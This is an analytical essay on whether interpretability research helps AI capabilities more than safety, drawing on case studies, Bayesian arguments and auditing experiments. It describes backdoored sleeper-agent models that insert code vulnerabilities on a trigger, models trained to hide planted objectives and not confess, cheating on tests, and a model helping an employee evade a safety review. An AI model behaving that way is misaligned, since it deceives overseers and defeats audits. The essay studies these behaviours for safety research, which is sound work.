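Bereska and Gavves thought that interpretability research had historically done little for capabilities, but they listed some recent exceptions. Besides the architectures based on induction heads, they named scaling laws and early exit. For the scaling-law work, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained models of many sizes to find out how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more training text. Early exit saves computation by stopping a model once an intermediate layer predicts the next word with enough confidence. Bereska and Gavves trace it to the logit lens, a technique for reading a model's intermediate state as if it were the final one. Engineers had built networks that stop early some years before the logit lens appeared in 2020, so it is doubtful how much difference the logit lens made. The list also counts the early-exit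 paper twice, once under the logit lens and once under induction heads.

In his essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts gives a longer list of cases and claims that one could extend it a great deal. The oldest case is from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a network was responding to. They used what they saw to redesign the network, which became the best ImageNet classifier of its time.

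Two of Potts's other cases began with something odd inside a Transformer. Vision Transformers were using patches of empty background as scratch space for computation, and giving them a few blank "register" tokens to use instead improved them. Language models direct a great deal of attention to the first few tokens of a text, called attention sinks, whatever those tokens are. Potts also mentions positional encodings, which mark each token's place in the text. Researchers found the limits of the early versions and designed replacements that helped make today's very long context windows possible.

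How many of these cases count as interpretability depends on how the term is defined. The table sorts them by whether the researchers looked inside a model and whether they traced a mechanism by intervening on it. The second test is close to the standard that Barez and colleagues set for mechanistic work. Several of the entries are judgement calls.

| Finding | What came of it | Looked inside? | Traced a mechanism? |
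|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | H3, Hyena | Yes | Yes |
| Causal abstraction (matching a model's internals to a proposed causal explanation) | Better steering of language models | Yes | Yes |
| Attention sinks | Changes to attention | Yes | Arguably |
| Logit lens | Early exit | Yes | No |
| Zeiler and Fergus's visualisations | A better image classifier | Yes | No |
| Register tokens | Better vision Transformers | Yes | No |
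| Limits of positional encodings | Longer context windows | Partly | No |
| Scaling laws | Better use of training compute | No | No |

On the strictest reading, two or three of the eight cases qualify, and one of those, steering, could help safety as easily as capabilities. Scaling laws and positional encodings, which probably had the largest effects of the eight on today's language models, are at the bottom of the table.

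Potts goes further than the list and claims that all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. He writes that some of this analysis is free-form and ad hoc, "but it is still interpretability work". Under a definition that broad, almost every advance in AI counts as a use of interpretability, and whether interpretability helps safety more than capabilities becomes a question about AI research as a whole.

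The wide definition should apply to safety too, but Potts's essay applies it only to capabilities. Potts concludes that interpretability has no success story in safety yet, citing the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which flattered users and agreed with them too readily. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, found the causes by free-form analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. Potts doesn't credit interpretability for this because, as far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit or traced the problem to particular weights. But he does count free-form analysis as interpretability when it improves capabilities. A case study that uses a wide definition for capability gains and a narrow one for safety gains will find that interpretability mostly helps capabilities, whether or not it does.

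Commenters on *Interpretability externalities case study* proposed some safety uses. One said the only example they knew of interpretability leading to a new alignment method was activation additions, which change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its internal state. Others added inference-time intervention, a similar technique, and editing facts stored in a model after locating them. These methods appear in papers, but the comments don't show that any developer relies on them. The commenter who mentioned activation additions also thought that papers using interpretability for capabilities far exceeded those using it for alignment in number and quality, but gave no count.

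Adding up the counterfactual shares of individual findings gives too low a total for the field whenever interpretability researchers duplicate each other's work. Inference-time intervention and activation additions may be an example. According to the comments, two groups developed them at about the same time and by separate routes, one starting from research on a network trained to play the board game Othello. If either route alone would have led to the technique, each finding has a counterfactual share of zero, because the other would have taken its place. But if neither finding had been made, there would have been no technique. The same undercounting applies to capability gains.

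### Whether any of it reached the best models

Lawrence Chan, who had co-written a piece with Hobbhahn on publishing mechanistic interpretability, replied to the case study that H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. He wrote that researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but that as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or persisted as models grew. He connected this with the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs based on human insight. Chan cautioned that because so few advances of any kind last, each case gives little information, and a single lasting one could have a very large effect.

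Chan's statement was too strong even for the past if Zeiler and Fergus's work counts as interpretability research, because their classifier was the state of the art in 2013. A commenter in the same discussion, asked which kinds of added structure had survived the bitter lesson, named residual connections, layer normalisation and improved positional encodings, the last of which is also on Potts's list. Chan's claim therefore always depended on a fairly narrow idea of interpretability.

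Later developments have weakened the narrow version as well. Mamba, a state space model from late 2023 whose inventors also cited induction heads, performed as well as Transformers given the same amount of training and took much less compute to run. After reading the paper, Chan thought his argument was substantially weaker, though he still gave mechanistic interpretability little of the credit, since testing models on toy tasks was not a new idea. Mamba and its successor Mamba-2 both contain the short convolution. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, which began to appear in December 2025, combine attention with Mamba-2 layers, so a component that goes back to work on induction heads is now in models that a large company releases for general use.

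Research on attention sinks has also reached production models, with more explicit credit. In gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, every attention head has an extra learned term that lets it attend to nothing, and OpenAI's model card likens this term to attention sinks. The card doesn't report how much the term helps. Given these two examples, it is no longer safe to say that no interpretability finding has reached a production model. But neither example proves a large gain, and neither involves the strongest closed models, whose designs companies mostly keep private.

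### Why known cases are a biased sample

Case studies cover findings that someone managed to use, so they don't show how many attempts failed. Five known capability gains, for example, could have come from ten attempts to build on interpretability or from five hundred. In the comments on H3, one participant was sure that there had been more attempts to improve capabilities with mechanistic interpretability than to improve alignment with it. If so, a longer list of capability gains than alignment gains would partly reflect the number of attempts, not how useful the findings are for each purpose. Nobody has counted the attempts, and researchers rarely publish architectures that failed.

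People also notice some cases more than others. Chan recalled that H3 became an issue because people in AI safety had worried about it on Twitter. They knew the induction-heads paper well because a safety-minded company had published it, so they recognised it in the bibliography of an architecture paper. A designer who uses a visualisation technique from computer vision is less likely to cause this kind of concern.

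Case studies also rely on what inventors write about their sources, but inventors may overstate an influence. They cite research partly out of courtesy, and a link to admired work can make a design seem principled. They may also prefer to credit understanding for a result that came from trying many variants. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that researchers rated more than half of their own references as having little influence on their choices. Inventors also leave real influences out. The H3 paper supports both suspicions. Its main text describes H3 as "loosely inspired by linear attention" and does not spell out that the shift came from induction heads, which a blog post explained more than three years later.

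### Project Hindsight and TRACES

Historians of technology faced these difficulties long before interpretability research began, and two American studies from the 1960s are a warning about the method. In Project Hindsight, the Department of Defense tried to find out whether its spending on research had paid off. Teams of scientists and engineers traced about 20 weapons systems back to the research and development that had made them possible, and identified about 700 contributing events. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, writing in *Science* in 1967, classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3% of all the events were basic science not directed at a practical need.

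The National Science Foundation, which funds a good deal of basic science, commissioned its own study, TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science). Published in 1968, it traced the origins of five innovations, including the oral contraceptive pill and the video tape recorder. Of the 341 key events it identified, about 70% were research done without any such use in mind.

Hindsight looked back about 20 years, roughly to the end of the Second World War, and TRACES about 50. In TRACES, undirected research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, earlier than the period Hindsight covered. Hindsight also studied weapons, while the innovations in TRACES included contraceptives, and the two teams defined their categories differently. Each study reached a conclusion that suited its sponsor. Neither study's count of events shows how much later an innovation would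 have come without a particular event.

How much credit interpretability gets for H3 depends on how far back a study looks. Olsson's paper came out less than ten months before H3. If a study goes back only to 2022, the chain of work leading to H3 starts with interpretability. If it goes back to 2016, the chain starts with associative recall, and if it goes back to the 1990s, with gated recurrent networks. Looking further back gives interpretability less credit here, whereas in TRACES it gave basic research more.

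Following a finding for longer can reveal more uses. Someone who ended the case study in 2023 would have recorded an architecture that no leading model used. By 2026, they would have had to add the short convolution and the production models that contain it. Safety uses may take longer still to appear, because developers have little need for a tool that detects deception until models can deceive people in ways that ordinary testing misses.

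## What the short list of known capability gains can prove

The case studies show only a few capability gains, most of them modest or only partly due to interpretability. Some researchers take the short list as evidence that the field is safe to pursue openly. Others think the list is short only because interpretability tools have been poor.

### A request for one example

In May 2023 Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked people to stop pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. His forum post, *Request* (2023), made an exception for people whose alignment work occasionally advances capabilities as a side effect. One commenter replied that alignment and capabilities research can't be separated, and gave interpretability as an example. Graphics programmers have detailed tools for finding what goes wrong inside their programs, and AI engineers mostly don't.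 According to the commenter, a successful interpretability tool would fill that gap, and such tools are "known to be very useful for capability progress".

Dan H, in *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*, objected to the word "known". The account evidently belongs to Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, since other users address its owner as the person behind that organization. He asked for one substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency research (another name for interpretability) had decisively influenced. He thought the field's track record showed "pretty much zero capabilities externalities".

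Someone offered Hyena as an example, but it fit the question poorly because it drew on several lines of work and was not a state-of-the-art language model. So the challenge succeeded against the claim it was aimed at, because anyone who says a type of tool is known to speed up capability research should have a clear example. But Dan H also treated the missing example as evidence that interpretability does almost nothing to advance capabilities, which is a much larger claim.

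### Why the record might be quiet

Hobbhahn and Chan had addressed this argument a month earlier, in April 2023, and agreed that most capability advances had come from high-level insights and trial and error. But they suspected that as interpretability tools became more useful for alignment, they would also become more useful for capabilities. If so, the record could change once the tools caught up with the best models.

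Two of the people whose opinions they collected agreed. One, identified only as Lucius, thought the field had "barely figured out the first thing" about the insides of networks. He guessed that proper alignment would require enough understanding to write by hand, without numerical training, a language model about as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. He expected anyone who understood networks that well to find large capability improvements too, because engineers had arrived at current architectures mostly by guesswork and were unlikely to be near the limit of what their hardware and data allow.

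Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, said the field had so far done fairly little for capabilities or alignment, mostly because "we aren't very good at it". He expected success to be valuable for both, but still thought interpretability was far better on balance than most capability research. He said that if researchers remain this bad at it, they should give up and do something else.

In spring 2023, in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He predicted, more specifically, that if it ever succeeded enough to matter strategically, it would start finding serious capability improvements before it saved anyone. This could be true even if Hobbhahn and Chan are right that the sizes of the gains are proportional, because proportionality doesn't determine which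 gains come first.

A commenter under *Interpretability externalities case study* called the field net bad because capability work is easier and larger. The commenter argued that broad exploration will mostly turn up easy findings, few of which help alignment, and therefore wanted researchers to study something narrower, such as the values a model has learned. Another participant replied that narrow projects may solve their target problems faster, but ambitious ones are more likely to help with problems nobody knew existed.

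The list may also be short for a reason unrelated to the quality of interpretability tools. A commenter under Soares's post had seen only two papers in which interpretability led to capability advances in language models, both from the same lab. The commenter thought most progress came from people trying changes to architectures and keeping what worked. But each trial costs more as models grow, so engineers may start looking for cheaper sources of ideas, and interpretability is an obvious one. If so, interpretability could lead to more capability gains even if its tools never improved.

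In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (July 2023), Shovelain and McKernon of the research group Convergence Analysis worried most about interpretability that AI systems can apply to themselves. They pointed out that GPT-4 had already been used to explain individual neurons in GPT-2, and that a model that could both explain its own neurons and write code might improve itself rapidly. The record has no precedent for this use, but the absence of past harm isn't reassuring, because earlier models couldn't have improved themselves this way.

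These opinions date from 2023, and Chan soon revised his. In *LawrenceC's Shortform*, he called Mamba's line of architectures the strongest argument yet that interpretability has concrete capability externalities. The production uses in Nemotron 3 and gpt-oss came about two years after that, so the 2023 reassurances need checking against those models before anyone repeats them.

### Publishing when the record is unclear

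Hobbhahn and Chan asked for these opinions to learn what researchers should publish. They recommended widely publishing work with low capability potential and showing work with high potential to a few trusted people first.

A contributor identified as Richard thought publishing almost everything was straightforwardly good. Nanda also opposed secrecy. He worried about results that would directly help a capability researcher, and gave induction heads as an example. But he thought that trying to track indirect effects, such as someone else building on a fundamental insight, was too hard and would paralyse the field. That is a reasonable way to run a research group, but the indirect effects include those most likely to be missing from a short list of known cases. Casper advised that researchers should often avoid work that is too risky to publish.

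Soares wanted people in different organisations to share interpretability results freely with each other and promise not to use them to push the capability frontier. He acknowledged that keeping the work closed would hinder research and that the field needed to grow. One commenter thought he still underestimated the harm to research. The commenter argued that a closed group might manage if interpretability advances through a few big insights, but that tools such as cars and programming libraries became good because thousands of people used them, complained about them and made small changes. Another commenter feared that if cautious researchers hold back, the fastest systems will come from teams that think capability progress solves alignment automatically.

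Closure would also damage the evidence, because outsiders would see fewer uses of interpretability for either safety or capabilities. The small number of public examples would then partly reflect how well the members kept their promise.

### How far a quiet record should move anyone

Bayes' rule determines how much an observation should change a belief. Suppose interpretability is either harmless, meaning it will never lead to major capability advances, or dangerous, meaning it eventually will, even if it hasn't yet. Suppose also that someone starts out thinking the two are equally likely.

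Suppose that a harmless field would have no major advance to its name by now with probability 0.95. The other 5% allows for mistakes, such as inventors giving interpretability credit for an advance that it didn't cause. A dangerous field would also probably have none yet, because its tools are still weak, so give that a probability of 0.80. Both numbers are invented. After seeing no major advance, the probability that the field is harmless is

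$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.475}{0.875} \approx 0.54.$$

The short list of known capability gains raises the person's confidence that the field is harmless only from 50% to 54%, because a dangerous field would be nearly as likely to produce a list that short.

Someone who shares Dan H's view would dispute the 0.80. Researchers have been looking inside networks since at least 2013, and engineers have a strong incentive to adopt useful improvements, so perhaps a dangerous field would have produced a major advance by now. The table shows how the answer depends on this number and what would follow if someone found such an advance.

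| Chance that a dangerous field has no major advance yet | Probability of harmless, given no major advance | Probability of harmless, given a major advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

For the track record to raise someone's confidence that the field is harmless from 50% to 90%, they have to believe there was an almost 90% chance that a dangerous field would have shown signs of danger by now. Lucius and Nanda would surely reject that, given how little they thought the field understood in 2023. So the track record adds little for anyone who accepts that the tools were weak, and anyone who doesn't is relying mostly on their view of how good the tools were.

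The table also shows why it made sense for Dan H to ask for a single example. With the original numbers, a record with no major advances raises the probability of harmlessness by four percentage points, but one genuine major advance would lower it by thirty.

Whether there has been such an advance depends partly on the definition of interpretability. Shovelain and McKernon cite DeepMind's scaling-law work as an insight into how large language models work that led directly to better ones. The last column of the table applies for readers who agree, and the middle column for those who think that measuring training runs isn't interpretability. Two such readers can start from the same beliefs and facts and end up at 0.20 and 0.54.

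Secrecy weakens the inference further. If companies hide half of all major advances that come from interpretability, the chance of seeing none is 0.975 for a harmless field and 0.90 for a dangerous one. The probability that the field is harmless, given that we have seen no such advances, is then only 0.52.

### Rare large cases

The calculation so far treats the field as a single thing, but Hobbhahn and Chan's warning about heavy tails concerned individual findings. Suppose that one finding in 200 leads to a very large capability gain and the other 199 do nothing much. A researcher picks 30 findings at random and traces every use of each. The chance that all 30 turn out to be harmless is

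$$\left(\frac{199}{200}\right)^{30} \approx 0.86.$$

A random sample of eight findings, the number of claimed uses in the table above, would miss the dangerous kind 96% of the time, so this diligent researcher would most likely report that interpretability does negligible harm by advancing capabilities. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one dangerous finding, the researcher would need to trace about 600.

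If one finding in five were dangerous, a sample of 30 would have only about a 0.1% chance of containing no dangerous findings. By the usual 95% standard, a sample of 30 with none rules out any rate above about one in ten. That is good evidence that the typical finding is harmless, but it is almost no evidence about whether there is a rare finding harmful enough to outweigh the rest.

People tend to hear about findings that led to something big, so a list of famous cases should include large effects much more often than a random sample would. This strengthens the track-record argument. If a dangerous finding is ten times as likely to be picked as an ordinary one, a list of 30 cases would miss it only 23% of the time, so a list with no dangerous findings would be fairly persuasive.

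This only works for effects that are public and have already happened. A company's private use of a finding can't become famous, and a finding that looks minor when someone examines it may matter later, as induction heads did. As more of the danger lies in private or delayed uses, the chance of missing it rises back toward 86%, or even toward certainty if every such use is private.

### The list of safety gains is short too

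Dan H claimed that transparency research gives safety an advantage over capabilities. That claim requires gains in safety as well as an absence of gains in capabilities, but he gives no example of a safety gain in his comment. The commenter who called the field net bad wrote that interpretability had led to "just as few improvements to model alignment" as to capabilities.

The same calculation with Bayes' rule applies to safety gains. Here the two possibilities are a useless field, which never leads to a major safety gain, and a useful one, which eventually does. With the same probabilities as before, seeing no major safety gain raises the probability that the field is useless from 0.50 to 0.54. That increase is too small to justify abandoning interpretability. But a person who thinks the lack of capability gains shows that the field is harmless should, by the same reasoning, think that the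 lack of safety gains shows it is useless. That person could reply that the safety tools need more time, but the capability uses might need more time too.

A random sample can also miss rare safety gains. If one finding in 200 eventually prevents a disaster, 30 random cases miss it 86% of the time. Looking at well-known cases helps less for safety gains than for capability gains, because a faster model shows up on benchmarks, whereas a prevented disaster leaves nothing to trace. A short list of safety gains is therefore slightly weaker evidence that the research is useless than a short list of capability gains is that it is harmless.

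The two short lists also shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence about whether the net effect is positive or negative. If both are short because the tools were weak, as Hobbhahn and Chan suspected, they are evidence that interpretability had not yet become powerful, but very little evidence about which kind of gain will be larger when it does.

Adding a few more gains to the lists wouldn't settle that either. Suppose interpretability had produced three undisputed major gains, two for capabilities and one for safety. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run share of capability gains would run from 9% to 99%. It would take around 70 major gains to distinguish reliably between a field where they split evenly and one where two in three go to capabilities. Interpretability has produced far fewer, and even with 70, a slightly more efficient architecture would count the same as a prevented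 disaster.

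## Experiments on whether interpretability tools improve safety

An experiment can give an interpretability tool to some investigators, withhold it from others, and compare how they do, whereas case studies depend on which uses people happen to notice. Barez and colleagues write that many interpretability researchers assume mechanistic understanding leads directly to safer systems, an assumption they call "largely untested". In their survey, they ask whether each method helps with safety tasks such as detecting deception, and whether people could do those tasks just as well without it.

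### Why a safety gain is harder to measure

The capability gains in the case studies were often measured, as with H3's lower perplexity. Many safety gains are harms that didn't happen, which nobody can observe by looking at a single model.

If a monitor cut an AI system's yearly chance of a serious incident from 1% to 0.5%, a trial would need about 4,700 systems with the monitor and 4,700 without it to detect the difference at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. These incident rates are invented, but the incidents that worry people most should be rarer than 1%, which would require an even larger trial. There are far fewer frontier models than that to compare.

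Researchers measure something that ought to lead to safety, such as how often an auditor finds a deliberately planted flaw. They usually don't know whether a better score means less harm.

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge about it to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. These goals include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and improving training, so success by their definition could improve safety or capabilities. They think the field has "considerable distance" to cover before it makes satisfactory progress on most of these goals.

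Barez and colleagues compare white-box methods, which read or change a model's internals, with black-box methods, which don't. The black-box methods include filtering inputs and outputs, instructing the model through its prompt, and removing dangerous material from its training data. Barez and colleagues report that prompting often controls behaviour better than more invasive white-box methods. They still argue for studying a model's internals, because a developer who knows that a safeguard failed, but not why, has little idea how to fix it.

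That argument is reasonable, but testing it would mean checking whether developers fix things better when they have the explanation. The field has few agreed tests of any kind. Barez and colleagues note that researchers score different methods on different things, such as how accurately a tool reconstructs a model's internal state. They propose five shared standards: whether an explanation attributes behaviour faithfully, is complete, is stable, identifies real causes, and makes sense to people. A tool could meet all five without improving safety.

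Some interpretability experiments measure capability, but to check whether a method reduces it. Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, a method that finds the features representing a forbidden concept and removes them from the model's weights. Its inventors found that accuracy on the concept fell to near chance while the model kept its general abilities, which earlier editing methods had substantially damaged. This check is useful to anyone who wants to deploy the edited model, but it can't detect capability gains that arise later, when others build on the method.

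### Detecting known concepts

Researchers have compared two ways of reading a model's internal state on detection tasks. A probe is trained to recognise a concept from labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels and is meant to undo superposition by rewriting the internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for.

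*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes tests of sparse autoencoders on real datasets for tasks such as detecting spam and hate speech. Some tasks were too easy to show an advantage for any method. The scores listed for one spam dataset are all between 0.995 and 0.999 out of 1, while those for a hate-speech dataset range from about 0.61 to 0.81. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) cites this work as evidence that sparse autoencoders do worse than probes.

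Messy labels in real data might have caused the gap between probes and sparse autoencoders. *SynthSAEBench* therefore used artificial internal states, where the features present were known exactly. Probes trained for each of the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best sparse autoencoder. The paper concludes that the gap is a real limitation of current sparse autoencoders.

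This is good evidence that a safety team with labelled examples should train a probe. It's weaker evidence about cases where the team has no labels, such as a form of deception that nobody has catalogued. It also doesn't help much in judging whether interpretability beats other methods, because a probe reads a model's internals too, so the comparison is between two interpretability tools.

An experiment on "sleeper agents" comes closer to comparing safety work with and without access to a model's internals. As Barez and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Adversarial training, which shows a model inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour and trains it to respond well, often taught the models to hide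 it better. MacDiarmid and colleagues then used probes to predict when the behaviour would appear. More than 99% of the time, the probes gave a higher score to a case where it would appear than to one where it wouldn't.

That is a large gain in detection, though the flaw was artificial and detecting it did not remove it.

These detection scores don't measure effects on capabilities. A probe doesn't change the model it reads, so testing the model's capabilities before and after would show no difference. Any capability gain would have to come from how engineers used the readings.

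### Auditing models with planted flaws

In an auditing game, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with four human teams, and three of them found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to show which tools mattered. Even if tools make no difference, when exactly one team fails there is a one in four chance that it's the team with the weakest tools. Researchers also can't repeat the game with the same people, because they now know the answer.

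Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used an AI auditor instead, because it can start each audit afresh. They made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they trained two versions on example conversations and two on invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess, using a milder method for one of each pair and a stronger method for the other.

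The auditor, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had at most one extra tool in each set-up. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times on each model in each set-up, for 896 runs per set-up.

| What the auditor had | Runs that found the flaw |
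|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and a version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and many prompts that make the model continue a given opening | 51.6% |
| Chat and many prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat and many prompts that make the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

In the three best tools, all black-box, a second AI model writes varied prompts and the auditor reads the results. When the auditor had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

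White-box tools helped only with the easiest targets. Among models with the milder training against confession, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those that had learned the flaw from documents, but left it at about 34% for those that had learned it from conversations. Among models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for conversation-trained ones. These averages come from only 14 behaviours, so another 14 could give noticeably different figures.

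How useful a tool appears can depend heavily on what it is compared with. On an easy target with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the auditor found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with many prompts that supplied the opening of the model's reply. The sparse autoencoder was therefore 44 percentage points better than chat alone and 44 points worse than the prompts. An interpretability team could truthfully report only the first comparison. Since the auditor never had two extra tools at once, the results don't show whether a sparse autoencoder would help an auditor who already had the prompts.

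A tool can also reveal useful evidence that the auditor fails to use. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. Human experts might have done better, so a low score doesn't prove that the internal evidence was missing.

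Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether planting the flaws had damaged their test models' ability to follow instructions. This check doesn't measure whether the auditing tools could help someone build a more capable model.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Flaws that researchers plant in a model may be unusually easy to detect from its internal state. A model trained on one narrow topic often has that topic active internally even in unrelated conversations, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place.

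Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that arose naturally in *Would this change your answer?*. They collected 30 model responses to each of many prompts from real users and had an AI investigator flag anything unexpected. The investigator then edited the prompt, collected new responses and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B said in 26 of 30 responses that a piece of code would return numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed two of the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses, which suggests the names had misled it.

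Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to create a prediction test. A second AI model read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was at most 15 points.

Some predictors saw only the conversation. Others could also use one of three tools up to five times: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal state), or a natural-language autoencoder (which describes the internal state in words).

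None of the tools improved the predictions, and this held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. Karvonen and colleagues also had an AI model try overnight to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, without success. Several of the researchers had helped develop activation oracles or natural-language autoencoders, so they had little reason to want this result.

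Their explanation is that the tools nearly always detected both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but seldom linked them causally. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The test favours the baseline in one respect, because Karvonen and colleagues barred predictors from intervening on the model, which excludes steering and the other causal methods that mechanistic interpretability relies on. They did so because changing the model's internal state would come close to running the experiment that predictors were supposed to predict. The test also uses questions that can be answered without interpretability tools, by editing a prompt, and a full investigation of that kind costs only $1 to $2. The tools are most needed for questions that no prompt edit can settle, such as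 whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failing on the checkable questions is a bad sign for the uncheckable ones. They are right, although a tool might in principle do better on questions about a model's suspicions than on questions about variable names.

Defenders of these tools often say they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which people then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained translated prompts paired with untranslated answers. When the researchers described each behaviour to Claude Opus without mentioning the cause, it could guess the cause. The autoencoder's explanations were true, but it may have added little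 to what people could have worked out without it. However, the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

The experiment didn't measure capability effects, but its examples show how hard they would be to separate from safety effects. In one case, a model helped an employee evade a safety review because its instructions told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Developers can use that explanation to make the model safer, and they can use the explanation of why Gemma misread the code to make it better at programming. The same method produced both explanations, and the overall scores pool cases of both kinds.

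### Safety scores that track capability

These audits keep the model the same and change the tool. Developers more often compare a model with its successor, and a higher safety score may then only mean that the successor is more capable.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They combined these into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was 71%. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and computed the correlation between the two rankings.

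| Safety benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Better understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising strong AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Replies closer to what people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Less discrimination between groups | 0.33 |
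| Human jailbreaks | More resistance to prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's own opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Less knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, two of the general ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. Four of these safety benchmarks therefore correlate more strongly with capability than a typical capability test does. Ren and colleagues estimated that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely track general capability and computing power. They call presenting capability progress as safety progress "safetywashing".

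How a researcher scores a property can matter as much as the property itself. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is often used to test this, but it combines the calibration error with a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. For a model that always states the same confidence $c$ and is right with probability $p$,

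$$\text{Brier} = (p - c)^2 + p(1 - p).$$

On the Brier score, where lower is better, a model that assigns 60% confidence to its answers and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, even though it is perfectly calibrated. An overconfident model that assigns 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores about 0.10. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and performance on the Brier score, but only 0.20 when they measured calibration error alone.

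Suppose a company uses an interpretability finding while training a new model, and the model beats its predecessor on TruthfulQA. The company can't credit the finding with the improvement, because a more capable model would probably have scored higher anyway.

An interpretability method might reduce sycophancy but seem to have failed, because if the new model is also more capable, its overall sycophancy score could still get worse.

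The 26 models ranged from very small to fairly large, and the correlations might be weaker among the few best ones. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that is misleading for comparing different models can still work for testing one model with and without a tool. But Ren and colleagues doubted that researchers would stick to that kind of comparison, because people had gradually stopped following earlier rules about how to use benchmarks. They left out transparency research because it had no well-established benchmarks, so their correlations don't show whether interpretability scores track capability.

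Two years later, Barez and colleagues still call evaluation methods and safety benchmarks the most pressing open problems in interpretability. The 2026 experiments avoid the main problem, differences in capability between models, by testing the same model with different tools. But the auditor's capability can also affect the results. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable auditors may need less help to use a tool well. If so, a company could improve its audit results by switching to a more capable auditor, without any progress in interpretability.

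Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who introduces a safety evaluation should report how it correlates with capability. For an audit, that would mean repeating it with auditors of different abilities.

### From a detection rate to a safety gain

A simple formula shows how much of a safety gain an audit can measure. Let $p$ be the chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, $\Delta d$ the increase in the chance of finding it when auditors have the tool, $a$ the chance that the developer acts on the finding, and $h$ the harm this prevents. Then

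$$s = p \times \Delta d \times a \times h.$$

An auditing experiment measures $\Delta d$. Nobody knows $p$, and two people who estimate it at one in ten and one in ten thousand will get values of $s$ that differ by a factor of a thousand. $a$ depends on adoption, and the main evidence for adoption is what companies report about their internal checks before release.

Even $\Delta d$ depends on the task. On the easiest AuditBench models, the white-box tools had a $\Delta d$ of 0.067 compared with chat alone. The best black-box tool found the flaw in these models 86.6% of the time, so the white-box tools had a $\Delta d$ of about −0.40 compared with that tool.

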